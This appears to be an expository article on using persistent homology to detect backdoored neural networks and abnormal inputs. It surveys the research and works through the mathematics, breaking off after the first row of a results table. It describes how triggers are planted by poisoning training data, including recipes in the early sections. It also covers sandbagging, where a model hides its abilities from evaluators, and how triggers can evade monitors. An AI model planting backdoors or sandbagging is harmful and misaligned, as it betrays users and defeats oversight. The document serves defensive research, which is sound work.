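# Topological data analysis as a detector of backdoors and abnormal inputs in neural networks

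## Hidden triggers, unusual inputs and what a detector must decide

Topological data analysis is a branch of mathematics that describes the shape of data. Its main tool, persistent homology, records the scales at which connected pieces and holes in a set of points appear and disappear. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to the inside of neural networks, hoping to detect networks in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour, and inputs that differ from the data a network learned from. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor or trojan. It appears only when a trigger is present, and the trigger may be a pattern in an image, a word in a prompt or some broader condition.

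The danger arises because training a large network is expensive, so many users download a finished model or pay someone else to train it, and they rarely see the training data. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to find out whether users could detect a trojan by inspecting such a model. Much of what follows draws on the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026).

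### How a backdoor gets into a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Layer i multiplies its input a_(i−1) by its weights w_i, adds constants b_i and applies a simple non-linear function φ. The results, a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i), are the layer's activations, and they become the input of the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so studying them requires running an input through the network. Language models work the same way on text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses models in which the activation of one token at one layer is typically a vector of 4,096 numbers.

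The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first showed in *BadNets* (2017). *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The attacker takes images of the handwritten digit 9, stamps a small white mark in the upper left corner and labels them 0. Each poisoned image is (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, m is a mask that equals 1 under the mark and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the content of the mark. The attacker then mixes these images into the ordinary training set. A network trained on this set classifies a plain 9 as 9 but a marked 9 as 0, while a clean network classifies both as 9.

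Poisoning a very small fraction of a language model's training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that contained a fixed number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

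A password-locked model is a more benign version of a backdoored model, which researchers build for testing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on two sets of examples. One set pairs prompts with a much weaker model's answers, and the other puts a password around similar prompts and pairs them with a strong model's answers. In their coding task, a 7-billion-parameter model writes programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contains the password.

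Here the password brings out the competence that a tester wants to see, and poor performance is the default, which reverses a malicious backdoor, where the trigger brings out bad behaviour. Such models are therefore useful stand-ins for sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities from evaluators, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses them that way. Fay and colleagues made their own from two open models, using 3,347 synthetic questions based on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They call the default state "locked" and the state with the password "elicited".

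### Why ordinary testing misses it

A buyer normally checks a model on held-out examples, which contain no trigger. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. A backdoored sign classifier also identified a real stop sign on the street as a speed limit sign, with 95% confidence, when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it.

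Sampling text from a language model without a prompt does little better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts this way from a backdoored model. Only one related to the backdoor, which is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and even that text would not have triggered it.

Guessing is also hopeless if the trigger must be matched exactly, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10^15 triggers of three tokens. How closely an input must match the trigger seems to vary. Souly and colleagues tested their models with strings that resembled the trigger, and these mostly failed to activate the backdoor. But in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attacker had never used as triggers also produced harmful answers, and their position in the prompt hardly mattered.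 Some backdoors are therefore easier to find by chance than the attacker intended, but a defender cannot rely on this.

Testing can also flag models that have no trojan. Reese and colleagues describe such false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category looks much like a trojaned one. Networks also learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" even though nobody planted them.

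### Triggered inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the model's training or calibration data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, formally defines a source as OOD if some region contains nearly all of its examples and almost none of the reference data. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a car is OOD, but a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution because its correct label is one of the classifier's classes.

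Whether an input is OOD doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A picture of a car given to an animal classifier is a nuisance at worst, and a polite question in Welsh is harmless but may be unlike anything in a monitor's English calibration set. A triggered input can be dangerous and still look ordinary, like the 9 with a mark in its corner. Whether it counts as OOD depends on which data it is compared with. Gu and colleagues checked that their corner pixel was dark in every clean image, so an image with a bright pixel there lies outside the clean data. But the poisoned training set contained many such images, and the network learned a response to the trigger from them.

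That response can be visible in the network's internal activations. In one of the street-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a fixed trigger. The models' internal features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly.

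The researchers in both cases knew the trigger, so they could compare inputs with and without it. A defender who does not know the trigger can only compare inputs with normal activity, which may be unreliable. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal representation towards those of harmless requests. A monitor that only measures resemblance to normal traffic could fail to flag such a prompt.

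There is still some reason to look at shape. A trigger has to override whatever else the input contains, so one might expect very different inputs to produce similar activations when they contain the trigger. This would rearrange the cloud of points that the activations form. Zheng and colleagues also expect neurons to act together differently, with short-cuts between early and late layers.

### Three different decisions

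In model-level detection, the defender has a whole network and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. Defenders vary greatly in what else they have. Zheng and colleagues first assume that the defender has all the training samples, including the poisoned ones. They then turn to the case they consider realistic, in which the defender has only the model and a few clean samples.

TrojAI contestants instead had reference models, labelled clean or poisoned, on which they could train a detector. The June 2020 round supplied 1,000 of these, and a language-model round in April 2024 supplied 12. In some cases contestants got only one clean and one poisoned model. The organisers deliberately cut the numbers to push contestants towards detectors that generalise. A defender with no samples or reference models can still compute statistics on the weights without running any inputs, though Reese and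 colleagues report that such methods work best on smaller models and with reference models for comparison.

In input-level detection, the defender must decide whether to trust a deployed network's answer to a single image or prompt. In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) score each input by how far the network's internal response departs from its typical response to training data with the same predicted label. This method requires normal training data but no abnormal examples.

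Other methods learn from known abnormal examples and need a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues use different categories of abnormal images for training and testing. The previous version of their benchmark let the categories overlap, which they say silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. A backdoor monitor trained on prompts containing the trigger raises the same concern, because a real defender would seldom have such prompts.

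Batch-level detection gives one verdict on a group of inputs. Fay and colleagues compute one summary of shape from the activations of each group of 4,096 prompts, which are either all normal or all adversarial. At each layer they draw 64 groups of each kind and train a classifier on some of them, so the defender needs many labelled attack examples. Detecting a single triggered prompt among thousands of ordinary ones is a different and probably much harder problem. Batches can also help a defender who has only normal data. Lacombe and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of scores from one day's inputs with earlier scores, since a sudden change probably means that the incoming data has shifted.

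### Reading the scores

Nearly every detector produces a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to raise the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of abnormal cases that it doesn't. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is allowed to rise. In a trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the defenders faced five models, two that hid their abilities and three that did not. Flagging all five would have caught the two but been useless, because it would not have distinguished them from the other three.

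The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random abnormal case gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and five abnormal inputs score 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The abnormal input scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. If the detector flags every score of 5 or more, it flags four of the five abnormal inputs and one of the four normal ones, a false alarm rate of 25%.

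TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after its early detectors were found to be right fairly often but to give badly calibrated probabilities, which the previous measure penalised. AUROC is suitable for comparing detectors in a contest, but it does not show where to set the threshold. It also does not account for how rare abnormal cases are, which matters a good deal to anyone running a monitor continuously.

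FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, describes a single threshold. Unfortunately "positive" has two meanings in this literature. Take 1,000 normal inputs and 100 abnormal ones:

- If normal inputs count as positive, one sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 950 of the normal inputs. FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that it accepts along with them, say 20 of 100, or 20%.
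- If abnormal inputs count as positive, one lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95 of the 100 abnormal inputs. FPR95 is then the share of normal inputs that it flags, say 600 of 1,000, or 60%.

The 20% is a miss rate and the 60% is a false alarm rate. A single detector with a respectable AUROC of about 0.89 can produce both figures.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, point out that papers cite one another while switching, without explanation, between counting normal and abnormal inputs as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal images as positive, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) counts abnormal ones. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts normal inputs as positive, but its version 1.5 counts abnormal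 inputs as positive.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, labels abnormal inputs positive but sets the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the normal data correctly. Under those definitions the FPR would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of abnormal inputs accepted as normal. Lacombe and colleagues report FPR at 95% TPR without saying which class is positive. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed.

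## How persistent homology turns a network into numbers

Topological detectors examine different parts of a network, but nearly all follow the same steps. The user chooses a set of points and a distance between each pair. Software then builds a growing family of shapes from these distances and computes its persistent homology. The user condenses the result into a short list of numbers and applies a classifier or a distance score to decide whether the network has a backdoor or the input is abnormal.

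The corners of a square with sides of length 1 are enough to show each step. In order around the square, they are A, B, C and D. The six distances between them are the four sides, each of length 1, and the two diagonals, each of length √2 (about 1.414). In a real detector the points might be neurons, words or whole prompts, but the calculation is the same because it uses only the distances between points.

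### From distances to a growing shape

The building blocks are simplices. A point is a 0-simplex, an edge between two points is a 1-simplex, a filled triangle is a 2-simplex and a solid tetrahedron is a 3-simplex. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains all their faces. A complex that contains the triangle ABC, for example, must also contain its three edges and three corners.

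The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε contains a simplex for every group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most ε. Two points get an edge once ε reaches the distance between them, and three points get a filled triangle once all three edges are present. Raising ε only adds simplices, so each complex contains all the earlier ones, and this nested family is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Each simplex enters the filtration when ε reaches the longest distance between any two of its points, which is called its filtration value.

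For the square, the shape changes at only three scales:

- At ε = 0 there are four separate points.
- At ε = 1 the four sides enter and form a ring with an empty middle.
- At ε = √2 both diagonals enter. Any three corners now have all their edges, so all four triangles and the tetrahedron enter too, and the ring fills in.

### Reading off the barcode

Each connected piece or loop gets a bar, which starts at the scale where the feature appears (its birth) and ends where it disappears (its death). The square has four 0-bars, one for each corner, all starting at 0. Three end at 1, where the sides merge the four pieces into one. The remaining piece has nothing left to merge with, so its bar never ends. The ring has one 1-bar, which runs from 1 to √2.

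To find loops automatically, the software needs a rule for which rings surround a hole. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. When boundaries are added, anything that occurs twice cancels. The ring AB + BC + CD + DA has no boundary, because each corner occurs twice. It counts as surrounding a hole until it becomes the boundary of some set of triangles. That happens at √2, when the triangles ABC and ACD enter. Their boundaries are AB + BC + AC and AC + CD + DA, and AC cancels in their sum, leaving the ring.

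The loops at a given scale form the group H₁ = ker ∂₁ / im ∂₂, where ∂ means taking the boundary. The kernel, ker ∂₁, contains the sets of edges that have no boundary. Dividing by the image, im ∂₂, treats two of these sets as the same if they differ only by the boundary of some triangles. This is why many different rings around one hole produce a single bar.

Zheng and colleagues describe the standard algorithm, which writes the boundary of each simplex as a column of a large matrix, orders the columns by filtration value, and adds earlier columns to later ones, much as in Gaussian elimination. This pairs each simplex that creates a feature with the simplex that ends it, and their filtration values are the feature's birth and death. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Short bars lie near the diagonal, where birth equals death.

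### From a barcode to a verdict

Most classifiers need a fixed number of inputs, but the number of bars varies from case to case. Fay and colleagues therefore reduce each barcode to a barcode summary of 41 numbers. These include the mean, standard deviation, median and quartiles of the births, deaths and lengths of the bars, similar statistics for the ratios of births to deaths, and the number of bars. Two further entries need a definition. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of the bars, and persistent entropy measures how evenly the bars share that total:

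E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = ℓᵢ / L

Here ℓᵢ is the length of bar i and L is the total length of all the bars. The formula applies only to finite bars, so it excludes the 0-bar that never ends. The square's three finite 0-bars each have a length of 1 and a share of one third, which gives E = log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The single 1-bar accounts for all the length in its dimension, so its entropy is 0.

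A second barcode has four 1-bars, which run from 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 4 and again 3 to 4. Their lengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75.

| | Square, finite 0-bars | Square, 1-bar | Second barcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bars | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean birth | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Mean death | 1 | 1.414 | 4.25 |
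| Total persistence | 3 | 0.414 | 8 |
| Persistent entropy (base 2) | 1.585 | 0 | 1.75 |

Four bars of equal length would have an entropy of 2, and n bars have an entropy of at most log n. A higher entropy can therefore mean that the bars are more even in length, that there are more of them, or both. Doubling every distance doubles the total persistence but leaves the entropy unchanged.

Entropies from different papers are not always comparable, because papers can use different logarithm bases. *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (Atienza, Gonzalez Diaz and Soriano Trigueros, 2018) uses base 2, which gives 1.585 for the square's 0-bars, whereas Fay and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give 1.099. Entropy on its own may be a weak signal. When Atienza and colleagues compared the 1-bar entropies of ten point clouds drawn from a normal distribution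 with those of ten drawn from a uniform one, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

A defender with labelled examples of normal and abnormal cases can train a classifier on these numbers. Zheng and colleagues compute 12 numbers for each network and pass them to a small neural network, while Fay and colleagues use logistic regression. A defender with only normal data can instead measure how far a new case lies from that data. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) uses both the distance to the nearest normal examples and the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of a class, which accounts for how widely the class varies in each direction.

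Lacombe and colleagues compare barcodes directly, without summarizing them first. This is easy because, for a given layer, their barcodes always have the same number of bars, each described by a single number. They sort the numbers in each barcode, subtract them pair by pair, average the squared differences and take the square root.

### Connected pieces and the minimum spanning tree

A spanning tree is a set of n − 1 edges that connects n points without forming a ring. A minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm of 1956 finds one by going through the edges from shortest to longest, keeping each edge that connects two separate pieces and discarding each edge that would close a ring.

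The 0-bars arise in the same way, as *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) shows step by step. Each edge that Kruskal's algorithm keeps merges two pieces and so ends one 0-bar, at a scale equal to the edge's length. An edge that it discards joins two points in the same piece, so the number of pieces stays the same. Triangles and larger simplices don't change the number either, because their corners are already joined by edges. The deaths of the finite 0-bars are therefore exactly the n − 1 edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, a result that *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) states as a theorem.

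The tree is minimal by an exchange argument. Divide the points into any two groups and suppose a spanning tree leaves out the shortest edge between them. Adding that edge closes a ring, and the ring must cross between the groups a second time, along a longer edge. Removing the longer edge gives a shorter tree, so the original tree wasn't minimal.

For the square, Kruskal's algorithm keeps three sides and discards the fourth side and both diagonals. The resulting tree has total length 3, which equals the total persistence of the finite 0-bars. *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) gives this equality for points in general. The mean death of the finite 0-bars is therefore the tree's average edge length, which measures how spread out the points are.

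Single-linkage clustering, a much older technique, starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. The merges happen at the same distances at which 0-bars end. A detector that uses only 0-bars therefore does single-linkage clustering and keeps only the merge distances, not which points are in each cluster. Such a detector doesn't need topological software, and good results from it don't show that loops or other complicated shapes matter. A fair evaluation would compare it with simpler measures of spread, such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour.

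These detectors also share a well-known weakness of single linkage: a few stray points can connect two distant groups. Take points on a line at 0, 1 and 2 and at 10, 11 and 12. The finite 0-bars have lengths 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, and the bar of length 8 corresponds to the gap between the groups. Adding points at 4, 6 and 8 replaces that bar with four bars of length 2, so the longest finite bar shrinks from 8 to 2 even though the two groups haven't moved.

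### How far a small change can move a barcode

Activations and correlations vary with the sample of inputs, so it matters whether a small error in them could produce a very different barcode. To answer this, one needs a distance between barcodes. The usual choice is the bottleneck distance, which pairs the bars of one barcode with the bars of the other. Pairing a bar from b to d with a bar from b′ to d′ costs the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. A bar can also go without a partner, at a cost of half its length, which is the cost of shrinking it to nothing around its midpoint. The cost of a whole matching is the cost of its worst pair, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest cost that any matching achieves. In symbols,

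d_B(X, Y) = inf_γ sup_x ‖x − γ(x)‖_∞,

where X and Y are the two persistence diagrams, including all the points on the diagonal, and γ ranges over the one-to-one matchings between them.

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the main result. Let f and g be two ways of assigning filtration values to the same simplices, with barcodes D(f) and D(g). Then

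d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ ‖f − g‖_∞.

Changing every filtration value by at most ε moves the barcode by at most ε. The theorem applies to quite general functions on spaces, and a filtration of a simplicial complex is a simple case.

*Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Skraba and Turner, 2021) gives a short proof for this case. The values move from f to g, each at a constant rate. As long as the order of the simplices stays the same, the same simplices create and end the same features. Each end of a bar is the value of one simplex, so it moves only as far as that value does. The order changes only a finite number of times, because two values that move at constant rates can cross at most once. At a crossing, the two simplices have equal values, and either order gives the same barcode. The movements between crossings add up to at most ε.

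One can check the theorem by stretching the square into a rectangle with sides of 1 and 1.1. Two sides grow by 0.1 and the diagonals grow from 1.414 to about 1.487, so the largest change in distance is 0.1. The finite 0-bars now end at 1, 1 and 1.1, and the 1-bar runs from 1.1 to 1.487. The best matching pairs each bar with its original counterpart, and the largest shift in any endpoint is 0.1, exactly the maximum the theorem allows.

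The theorem also implies that removing the loop takes a change of at least 0.207, because the 1-bar has a length of 0.414 and leaving it unmatched counts as half its length. A change of that size is enough, because lengthening the sides and shortening the diagonals by 0.207 makes all six distances equal to 1.207, as in a regular tetrahedron. The sides and diagonals then enter together, so no loop forms. *Optimal topological simplification of discrete functions on surfaces* (2010) uses the same reasoning to show that a change of at most δ must leave at least as many features as there were bars longer than 2δ.

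Zheng and colleagues use the theorem to justify estimating correlations from a sample. If every estimated correlation is within ε of its true value, the estimated barcode is within ε of the true barcode. Under their assumptions, the number of inputs needed grows with 1/ε² but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The theorem doesn't cover the addition of new points, and it doesn't guarantee that every summary of a barcode is stable. For example, a tiny change can alter the number of bars by creating many short ones.

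### Four ways to choose the points

The meaning of a loop depends on what the points represent, and detectors have used four main constructions. In the first, the points are neurons. Zheng and colleagues run a set of inputs through the network, record each neuron's activations, and define the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the correlation between their activations. The distance is 0 for neurons that rise and fall together, 1 for uncorrelated neurons, and 2 for neurons that always move in opposite directions.

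This is not a distance in the strict sense. If neuron a has a correlation of 0.707 with b, and b has the same correlation with c, then a and c can still have a correlation of 0. The route from a to c through b then has a length of 0.586, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1. The filtration still works because it only needs a value for each pair.

A loop in this construction is a ring of neurons in which each one correlates with its neighbours but much less with the neurons across the ring. Zheng and colleagues focus on loops that contain an edge between an early layer and a late one. They interpret such an edge as a short-cut, in which a late neuron that influences the output responds closely to an early neuron that recognises the trigger. The construction gives one barcode for the whole network, so it suits model-level detection. The barcode also depends on the inputs, so a different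 set could give a different barcode for the same network.

Lacombe and colleagues also use neurons as points, but link them using the network's own connections, for one input at a time. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the edge from neuron i to neuron j has strength |W(i, j) · x(i)|, where W(i, j) is the weight of the connection and x(i) is the activation of neuron i. Strong edges enter first, so the barcode consists of the edge strengths of a maximum spanning tree. Each input has its own barcode at each layer, which makes the method suitable for input-level detection. Lacombe and colleagues note that an earlier method, neural persistence, uses the weights without the activations. It describes the network itself, so it could only help with model-level detection.

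The simplest loop in this graph consists of two neurons that both strongly drive the same two neurons in the next layer. Lacombe and colleagues discard loops, which is reasonable because no loop ever fills in. Filling one in requires triangles, and none can form because edges run only between the two layers. Between two layers of 64 neurons there are 4,096 edges, of which 127 belong to the spanning tree and the other 3,969 each create a loop that lasts forever, so only the births of these loops could carry any information.

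Pollano and colleagues treat the tokens of a text as points. A language model contains many attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. For a text of n tokens, each head computes an n × n table in which the entry wᵢⱼ measures how strongly token i draws on token j. The distance between two tokens is 1 − max(wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ), so strong attention in either direction makes them close. Taking the larger value discards the direction of attention. BERT, the model in their experiments, has 144 heads, so it produces 144 barcodes for each text. These barcodes describe a single input, so they can be used for input-level detection.

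A loop here is a ring of tokens with strong attention between neighbours and weak attention across the ring. In a Vietoris–Rips filtration, the smallest possible loop has four tokens, like the square, because three tokens that are all connected immediately form a filled triangle. Pollano and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a hole appears when three tokens connect to one another and disappears when a fourth joins them.

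For batch-level detection, Fay and colleagues represent each prompt as a point, the activation vector of its last token at one layer. A loop would mean that some of these points form a ring around an empty region, with each point close to the next.

They also have a variant that works on a single prompt. Each neuron becomes a point in the plane, whose coordinates are its activation in one layer and the activation of the neuron with the same index in another layer. For neighbouring layers, most points lie close to the line where the two activations are equal, and loops can form when some points lie away from it. This gives a barcode for each prompt, which could in principle be used to classify individual inputs.

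### What a barcode leaves out

Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) note in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that shifting, rotating or reflecting a cloud of points leaves its barcode unchanged, because the distances between the points stay the same. This could seriously limit a topological detector, which can only detect a trigger that changes the distances between activations. For example, if a trigger added the same large vector to every activation in a batch, the triggered and original batches would have identical barcodes, even though a simple linear classifier could separate them perfectly.

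Even clouds with different distances can share a barcode. For example, a cloud could have three points, one at the hinge where two rods of lengths 1 and 2 meet and one at each free end. At any angle between about 76 and 180 degrees, the free ends are at least 2 apart, so the finite 0-bars end at 1 and 2. There is no loop, so the barcode is the same at all these angles. Beers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the complete set of barcodes does determine a cloud up to shifts, rotations and reflections, but detectors rarely use that much information. A group of 4,096 prompts with 4,096 activations each has about 16.8 million coordinates, which Fay and colleagues reduce to 41 numbers per barcode.

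The barcode ignores positions and labels, so it stays the same if one renumbers a network's neurons. This makes it possible to compare networks whose individual neurons do not correspond. Fay and colleagues make a similar point about comparing models of different sizes and architectures.

The barcode also doesn't record which points formed a feature. The software can report the edge that closed a loop, but that answer may be unreliable. In the square, all four sides enter at the same scale, so the choice of closing edge is arbitrary. If one side becomes slightly longer than the others, it becomes the closing edge, and a tiny change to another side can make that side the closing edge instead. The 1-bar hardly changes in either case. *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations* (Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner, 2015) calls this the "Fundamental Conundrum" of topological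 data analysis, because users want to locate the most important features, but the locations are unstable.

They demonstrate it on scans of brain arteries, where earlier work had found that the length of the 28th-longest 0-bar correlated with age. For one person, they located the point where the corresponding piece first appeared and drew a ball around it. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with a little random noise added to the data. The point fell inside the ball in only about 47% of the runs. They propose reporting this kind of frequency along with the location. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with loops. Many different rings can surround the same hole, so the neurons in the ring they display depend partly on the algorithm that selects it.

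A barcode contains no information about meaning. Two groups of prompts on unrelated subjects would have the same barcode if the distances within each group were the same. Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret the loops they find. A detector based on barcodes might therefore correctly flag a batch of prompts but give an investigator little idea of what the attacker was trying to do.

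## Telling a backdoored model from a clean one

Zheng and colleagues published the main topological detector for whole models in 2021, with some funding from TrojAI. It treats neurons as points and 1 minus their correlation as the distance between them. The defender needs only a few clean images for the network under test, but also needs a collection of other networks already labelled clean or backdoored.

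### From a few clean images to a verdict

A handful of images is too few to estimate how strongly two neurons correlate, so the detector makes more. It makes many copies of each clean image and, in each copy, changes one randomly chosen pixel to a random value within the permitted range. The altered images are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the method relies on a backdoor also changing how neurons respond to small local changes.

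The remaining steps are:

1. Run all the altered images through the network and compute the distance between every pair of neurons.
2. Build the Vietoris–Rips filtration, up to triangles, and compute its 0-bars and 1-bars.
3. Reduce the barcode to 12 numbers, which include the length of the longest bar, the mean death and the mean midpoint of the bars.
4. Classify the network from these numbers, using a small neural network trained on the labelled models.

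The second step takes the most computation. Zheng and colleagues timed their software on networks represented by 1,496 neurons each, which form about 1.1 million pairs and 557 million triangles.

### Seventy backdoored networks against seventy clean ones

Before building the detector, Zheng and colleagues checked whether backdoored networks differed detectably from clean ones. They trained 70 ResNet18 networks, a common 18-layer image classifier, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and another 70 on a poisoned version of it. Both groups were about equally accurate on clean images. They then ran all 140 networks on the poisoned dataset, including images with the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

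The mean death of the 0-bars was lower and the longest 1-bar was longer in the backdoored networks than in the clean ones, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with altered clean images in place of the poisoned data and still found significant differences.

The mean death is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so a lower value means that neurons in the backdoored networks correlated more strongly with their closest counterparts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, so more of its neurons are active and more of them correlate through intermediate neurons. This may be right, but ordinary clustering could also measure the effect.

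The result for loops is more distinctly topological. Zheng and colleagues often found an edge joining a neuron in an early layer to one in a late layer in the longest-lasting loops of backdoored networks, but hardly ever in those of clean networks. They interpret this edge as the shortcut they expected between recognising the trigger and giving the answer.

A closer test only partly supported this shortcut hypothesis. Zheng and colleagues fed the networks triggered images and counted how many layers each relevant edge crossed. They averaged this count over 1,000 edges that end 0-bars in each network, and the average was higher in the backdoored networks (p < 0.001). The difference was weaker for the longest edge in each of the 500 most persistent loops (p = 0.017). Only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long shortcuts in their top loops, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain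 why these networks differ from the rest.

The detector therefore can't rely mainly on long shortcuts. It correctly classified 87% of MNIST ResNet18 networks, half of them backdoored, so it caught at least about three quarters of the backdoored ones. A correlation also doesn't show that the early neuron drives the late one. Testing that would require switching off the early neuron and checking whether the trigger still works.

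### What the two theorems prove

The first of the preprint's two theorems states that a clean and a backdoored network with different barcodes exist, and its proof constructs them. The data form two clusters of different classes, at the lower left and lower right of a plane. The trigger moves points upwards, which creates two more clusters at the upper left and upper right, and the attacker swaps the labels of these two. Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons, and each neuron outputs only 0 or 1. The clean network classifies a point only by whether it is on the left or right, while the backdoored network must combine this with whether the point is at the top or bottom.

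One can work out the barcodes by hand, using all four clusters as inputs. The clean network's eight neurons form two groups of four. Neurons always agree within a group and always disagree across groups, so there is no loop. In the backdoored network, each second-layer neuron responds to one cluster and has a correlation of 0.577 with each of the two first-layer neurons it combines. These eight links form a ring at a distance of 0.423. The second-layer neurons have correlations of −1/3 with one another, so they connect at a distance of 1.333, which fills in the ring.

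The resulting 1-bar has a length of 0.91. Zheng and colleagues state that the bottleneck distance between the barcodes is at least 0.9, but they seem to have used the bar's full length. An unmatched bar counts for only half its length, so the distance is about 0.46. The barcodes still differ, as the example is meant to show.

The theorem doesn't show that training would produce either network, or that backdoored networks in general have longer loops. In the published version, Zheng and colleagues call it a proposition and note that the example need not resemble real poisoned data. The theorem also doesn't link loops specifically to backdoors. If the swapped labels were correct, the second network would be a correct solution to the task and would have the same loop.

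Theorem 2 concerns the number of inputs, n, needed to estimate a barcode. It requires

n ≥ 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²),

where N is the number of networks and m is the largest number of neurons in any of them. R is an upper limit on the product of two neurons' activations, and r is a lower limit on any neuron's average squared activation. With at least this many inputs for each network, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimated barcode is within ε of the true one. The proof uses a standard inequality to limit the error in each correlation, adds up the chances of failure over all pairs and all networks, and then applies the stability theorem.

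In the most favourable case, R and r both equal 1. For 140 networks of 1,496 neurons, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula then gives about 36,000 inputs per network.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, here the world's images. Thousands of altered copies of a few images do not meet this assumption, so at best the estimate converges to the barcode for altered copies of those few. The theorem also does not imply that the true barcodes of clean and backdoored networks differ; only experiments can show whether they do.

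### Results on image classifiers

Zheng and colleagues trained 500 networks on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Half had a backdoor triggered by a mark in a random corner of the image. For each type of network, they trained the detector on 80% of those networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times.

They compared it with four baselines. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a network's predictions. DFTND compares a network's internal response to a clean image with its response to an adversarially altered one. ULP learns a few artificial test images to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently. The last baseline classifies networks using simple statistics of the same correlation matrix, such as its five largest singular values. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

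| Networks | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Correlation statistics | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
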